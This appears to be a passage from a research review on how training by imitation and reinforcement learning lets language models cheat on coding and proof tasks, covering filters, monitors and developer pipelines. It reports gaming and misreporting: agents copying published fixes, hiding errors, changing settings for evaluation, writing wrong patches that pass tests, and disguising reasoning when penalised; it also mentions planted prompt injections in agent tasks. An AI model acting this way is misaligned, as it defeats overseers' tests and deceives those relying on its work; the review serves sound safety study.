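Only two models cheated on more than about 5% of tasks when they were not prompted to cheat. One was trained on the imperfectly filtered data, and the other on all the data without any countermeasure. Perfect filtering kept unprompted cheating low but did not make the model cheat less when prompted to. The perfectly filtered data contained no cheating to imitate and no examples that taught the model to refuse.

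The result also shows that perfectly filtered data, which increased cheating in GPT-4o-mini, do not always do so. However, it comes from only one training run per method. It is also not clear that a model should refuse to cheat when a user explicitly asks it to, and Ward and colleagues treat the 0% as evidence that routing can remove a tendency, not as a recommendation. The random labels were easier to learn from than those of a real monitor, which would tend to miss the same kinds of cheating each time.

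### What a filter can guarantee when the model imitates whole responses

A perfect filter guarantees that no training example ends in cheating. This would guarantee an honest model only if training made the model reproduce the accepted responses exactly, on the prompts they came from. In practice, fine-tuning generalizes beyond its data, and a few passes over the examples may teach some parts of a response better than others.

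If the filter misses some cheating, the risk of reinforcing it is again greatest on hard problems. If all cheats pass the tests and a monitor misses a random 10% of them, cheating becomes more common relative to honest attempts on problems where honest attempts succeed less than 10% of the time. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, all the unmonitored GRPO runs learned to cheat on the hard problem set, but only 60% did on the easy set.

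Filtering the reasoning as well as the answer would address the GPT-4o-mini result more directly. A developer could discard any response that considers special-casing, or delete the reasoning and train on the program alone. Discarding responses requires a judge that can recognize suspicious reasoning, and that judge would make its own systematic errors. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalizing suspicious reasoning led models to disguise it. A model can't adapt to the judge during a single round of filtering, but the filter would still keep any disguised reasoning the model already produced. Repeated rounds could make that reasoning more common.

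## Reports from developers' training pipelines

Developers of large models usually combine imitation with reinforcement learning. They rarely publish runs that differ only in training method, so their technical reports show how they guard against flawed graders but not which method leads models to exploit a grader less.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, describes a pipeline that alternates the two methods.

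1. Fine-tune the base model on a few thousand solutions. An earlier model, trained only by reinforcement learning, drafted them. DeepSeek kept the readable drafts with correct answers and had them polished.
2. Train with GRPO on mathematics, code, science and logic problems, using answer matching and unit tests as the grader.
3. Draw several responses per prompt from the resulting model and keep the correct ones. Fine-tune the base model afresh on about 600,000 of these and about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation.
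4. Train with GRPO again, adding reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The third step is rejection-sampling fine-tuning on samples from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Tricks the model learned in step 2 can therefore carry over through the samples, as can happen in ReST-EM.

DeepSeek used different graders in the two steps. It did not use learned reward models for reinforcement learning on reasoning problems because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs. For the filter in step 3, it added problems that fixed rules could not grade and had DeepSeek-V3, another of its language models, compare responses with reference answers. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks.

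DeepSeek used a language model to filter reasoning data but not to reward reasoning. This fits the theory that a policy has little chance to adapt to a judge in one round of selection. That may not have been DeepSeek's motive, though, and a judge with a reference answer is probably harder to fool than one without. In describing the 600,000 samples, DeepSeek gives no estimate of the share that are wrong. Each percentage point would mean about 6,000 accepted errors.

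The reward models in step 4 did cause problems. DeepSeek shows a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps, and warns that using them for longer may lead to reward hacking.

The journal version, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives scores after each stage.

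| Benchmark | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The fresh model was about as good at reasoning as the model it was trained to imitate. Guo and colleagues attribute the larger gains in code editing and general requests to the extra data, so the table does not isolate the effect of rejection sampling. The scores also don't show whether a larger share of the correct answers rest on faulty reasoning.

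According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed much the same recipe.

### Filters in newer pipelines

Some newer pipelines try to remove right answers that the model reached by luck. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for agents that act in the physical world, also places rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. Its developers drew four responses per question and favoured questions on which the retained responses agreed. If a model guesses at random among four options, the chance that all four guesses are right is 0.4%. But agreement does not protect against a systematic error, such as always adding up the sides of the garden.

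*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains models to answer questions about weather data. A response qualifies only if the server recorded a call to the tool that the question requires, so a lucky guess made without data fails. A recorded call does not prove that the model used the result, but it is harder to fake than a claim in the response. The response must also have a valid format and come from a run without infrastructure failures. The developers kept at most two responses per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, fewer turns and less text.

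Other developers filter only on the outcome of a task. In *Marathoner* (2026), Kimi K3 attempted about 53,000 software tasks through three agent programs. The developers kept the 40,820 trajectories (full records of an agent's work) that passed every unit test and used them to train a weaker, 9-billion-parameter model. If each program tried each task once, about a quarter of the attempts passed. The tasks were evidently hard for Kimi K3, and precision tends to be low on hard tasks.

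Outcome checks can be much stricter when the task is easy to check. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find inputs that make two programs for the same problem give different outputs. Running both programs shows whether the outputs differ. The main weakness is that an input may break the problem's rules, and the check relies on programs written by a language model to catch this. They fine-tuned the model on about 60,000 successful attempts by a larger model and then used GRPO with almost the same check.

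*Marathoner* and this project both train a student model to imitate a teacher, so the student may pick up tricks that later reinforcement learning amplifies, as in the Countdown-Code experiment.

### Cheating during MiMo-V2.6's training

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's October report on two large models, describes a short supervised stage followed by GRPO. Each GRPO step used about 25,000 attempts, mostly at coding tasks. The report also includes a measurement of cheating during training, which DeepSeek's account of its filtered data lacks.

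Many of the coding tasks ask an agent to repair an old bug in an open-source project, so a published fix already exists. In one case, an agent working on pytest, a Python testing tool, installed a newer release and read the corrected source. A patch copied this way can be entirely correct, so stricter tests would not catch the cheating.

Xiaomi removed leftover files and later version history that could reveal solutions, and it blocked network access to published fixes. It then had a "hack agent" search the task environments for other ways to cheat, closed the gaps the agent found, and repeated the search until the agent found none. The agent found many that Xiaomi had not seen models use in training. *Marathoner*, by contrast, enabled network access in all its sandboxes, though its tasks were synthetic and may have had no published fixes.

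Xiaomi also audited the tests. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and a second agent judged every patch against the task description. Xiaomi reviewed the task if the second agent disagreed with the tests. This can expose both incorrect patches that the tests accept and correct patches that they reject, but Xiaomi's description of the audit gives no rate for either.

Another agent compared attempts at the same task. When it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or external answer, the attempt received zero reward and GRPO treated it as a failure. Wong and colleagues would call this a penalty rather than screening. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both models.

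Two percent of 25,000 attempts is still about 500 attempts with detected cheating per step, although most of these would have earned no reward if the corrections worked as intended. The figure excludes undetected cheating and honest but wrong patches that pass the tests.

The comparing agent also ranked the patches that passed, and Xiaomi shifted credit towards the better ones. Without this ranking, policies increasingly hid errors, loosened input checks and changed settings just for the evaluation. With it, they tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request. This is a rare published comparison of two runs. Because both used GRPO, it shows the value of a better grader but doesn't test a different training method.

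For some easier tasks, Xiaomi multiplied the test result by a grader's scores for the quality of the solution and the agent's conduct. A patch that fails the tests earns zero however high those scores are, so a policy cannot earn reward from the grader's scores alone. A correct patch that the tests wrongly reject also earns zero.

Xiaomi also used imitation to reduce cheating. Before reinforcement learning, it trained the models on examples in which MiMo recognizes its own cheating, corrects its reasoning and continues honestly. Xiaomi says this helped but gives no figures. GPT-4o-mini cheated more after training on honest answers, but the reasoning in those answers had no such corrections added.

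### Wrong patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. An agent reads a report and writes a patch, which is graded pass or fail by hidden tests.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect patches that would pass. The model succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks (reported as 28.5%). The sample covered only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so this is not an estimate of the rate across all 500 tasks. Even if the 49 tasks had been chosen at random, the 95% interval would run from about 18% to 42%.

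The 28.5% figure is the share of tasks on which a model that was trying to fool the tests succeeded, not the share of passing trajectories that are wrong. Suppose a developer trains on the same number of passing trajectories from every task. If 5% of those from the vulnerable tasks are wrong, those errors make up 1.4% of the training set, or 14% if half are wrong.

Rajan also compared results from 134 agents submitted to the benchmark. Among tasks with the same human-rated difficulty, the agents passed the vulnerable ones about 14 percentage points more often than the others. Rajan takes this as a sign that agents do produce wrong patches that pass. But the vulnerable tasks may be easier in ways the ratings don't capture. All 134 comparisons also use the same 49 tasks, so their consistency is weak evidence about other tasks.

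Studies of patches that agents wrote without trying to fool the tests give more direct evidence. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. Stronger tests can also be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the SWE-ABS team first had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the reference solution. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests, 65 of 105 failed on the reference solution.

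Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, examined SWE-Gym, a training collection. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something the original code did correctly. By this standard, 26.1% of the 1,854 distinct passing patches from a 9-billion-parameter model were wrong, and another 37.3% were undetermined. If the verdicts are right, at least 26% of the data would have been wrong, and possibly as much as 63%, had a model been fine-tuned on all of these patches.

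Wrong patches made up between 19% and 36% of passing patches at every level of difficulty, so dropping hard tasks would not remove them. This differs from the earlier calculations, which assumed the verifier had the same false-positive rate on every prompt. If a task's tests never run a nearby function, every patch that breaks that function can still pass, and the task will look easy.

Tests that reject correct work can also distort the training data. One issue in pandas, a data-analysis library, asked for a warning about an outdated feature but did not specify the wording. The hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Four others failed for the wording alone. Keeping only the passing attempts would therefore favour recall of the published code. Random false negatives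 did no measurable harm in Zhou and colleagues' imitation experiments, but the false negatives from this test are systematic.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO. Removing or repairing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes raised scores on two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference. The benchmarks might have missed an improvement, because their own tests also accept wrong patches. But the policy trained with the new tests passed them at most 1.8 points more often than one trained without them, so it had hardly adapted to them. Zhang and colleagues did not test imitation, which accepted errors clearly harmed in the earlier experiments on short programs.

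Carefully written tests can also miss incomplete solutions. The larger MiMo-V2.6 model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark with hand-written checks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during reinforcement learning. *Veritas* (2026) reports that on 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, a reference solution still received full marks after the researchers deleted one block of its changes. The score therefore could not always have revealed incomplete patches from MiMo, though this does not show that any were incomplete.

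### Formal proofs

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement-learning data because their correctness is hard to determine. Formal theorem proving avoids this problem because the model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. A lucky guess or a faulty step should therefore almost never pass. Developers have used expert iteration in this setting.

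However, the checker cannot verify that the formal statement matches the intended problem. For example, a faulty translation might give a triangle sides of 1, 2 and 4 and also assume that any two sides add up to more than the third. These assumptions contradict each other, so any value for the triangle's area can be proved, and the checker will correctly accept the proof.

Such mistakes matter most on hard problems. If 1% of statements are contradictory and the policy proves all of those but only 1% of the sound ones, about half of the problems it solves are contradictory. Keeping one proof per problem would then give an error share of about 50%, even with a perfect checker. A developer can reduce the risk by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone and discarding any problem where it succeeds.

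### Agents that must follow rules

An agent can also complete its task while breaking a rule, for instance by sending money to someone the user never named. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) filtered an agent's trajectories for both success and rule-following. The agent, Qwen3-8B, handled banking, travel and office tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions in the text its tools returned. A fixed program derived from a written policy checked every action.

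Yu first fine-tuned the model on its own accepted trajectories, then used DPO to train it on pairs of accepted and rejected trajectories.

| Training | Trajectories that break a rule | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of successes | 30.8% | 5.4% |
| Imitation of successes that break no rule | 28.8% | 5.5% |
| The same, then DPO against rule-breaking | 10.3% | 0.5% |
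| The same, then DPO against failures that break no rule | 31.9% | 6.5% |

Filtering for rule-following added little to filtering for success, partly because 158 of the 181 successful trajectories already followed the rules. The model trained on those 158 still broke rules in 28.8% of new trajectories. Exact imitation would have eliminated rule-breaking on the training tasks, but the small set of good examples did not teach the model which actions to avoid.

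Using violations as rejected examples worked much better. DPO brought no improvement when the rejected examples contained no violations (last row). The result supports learning from rejected responses, but it doesn't show that GRPO would do as well, because Yu did not run a policy-gradient method.

The same rule-checking program supplied the training labels and measured the violations, so the 10.3% excludes any kind of violation the program cannot recognize. The benchmark's record of successful attacks is separate evidence of the improvement. The program also rejected some legitimate work. In 26 of the 71 successful trajectories with a forbidden action, the user had requested that action. Overall task success did not fall after DPO, but in one training run, success on travel tasks that required the agent to change something, such as a booking, fell from 64.3% to zero.
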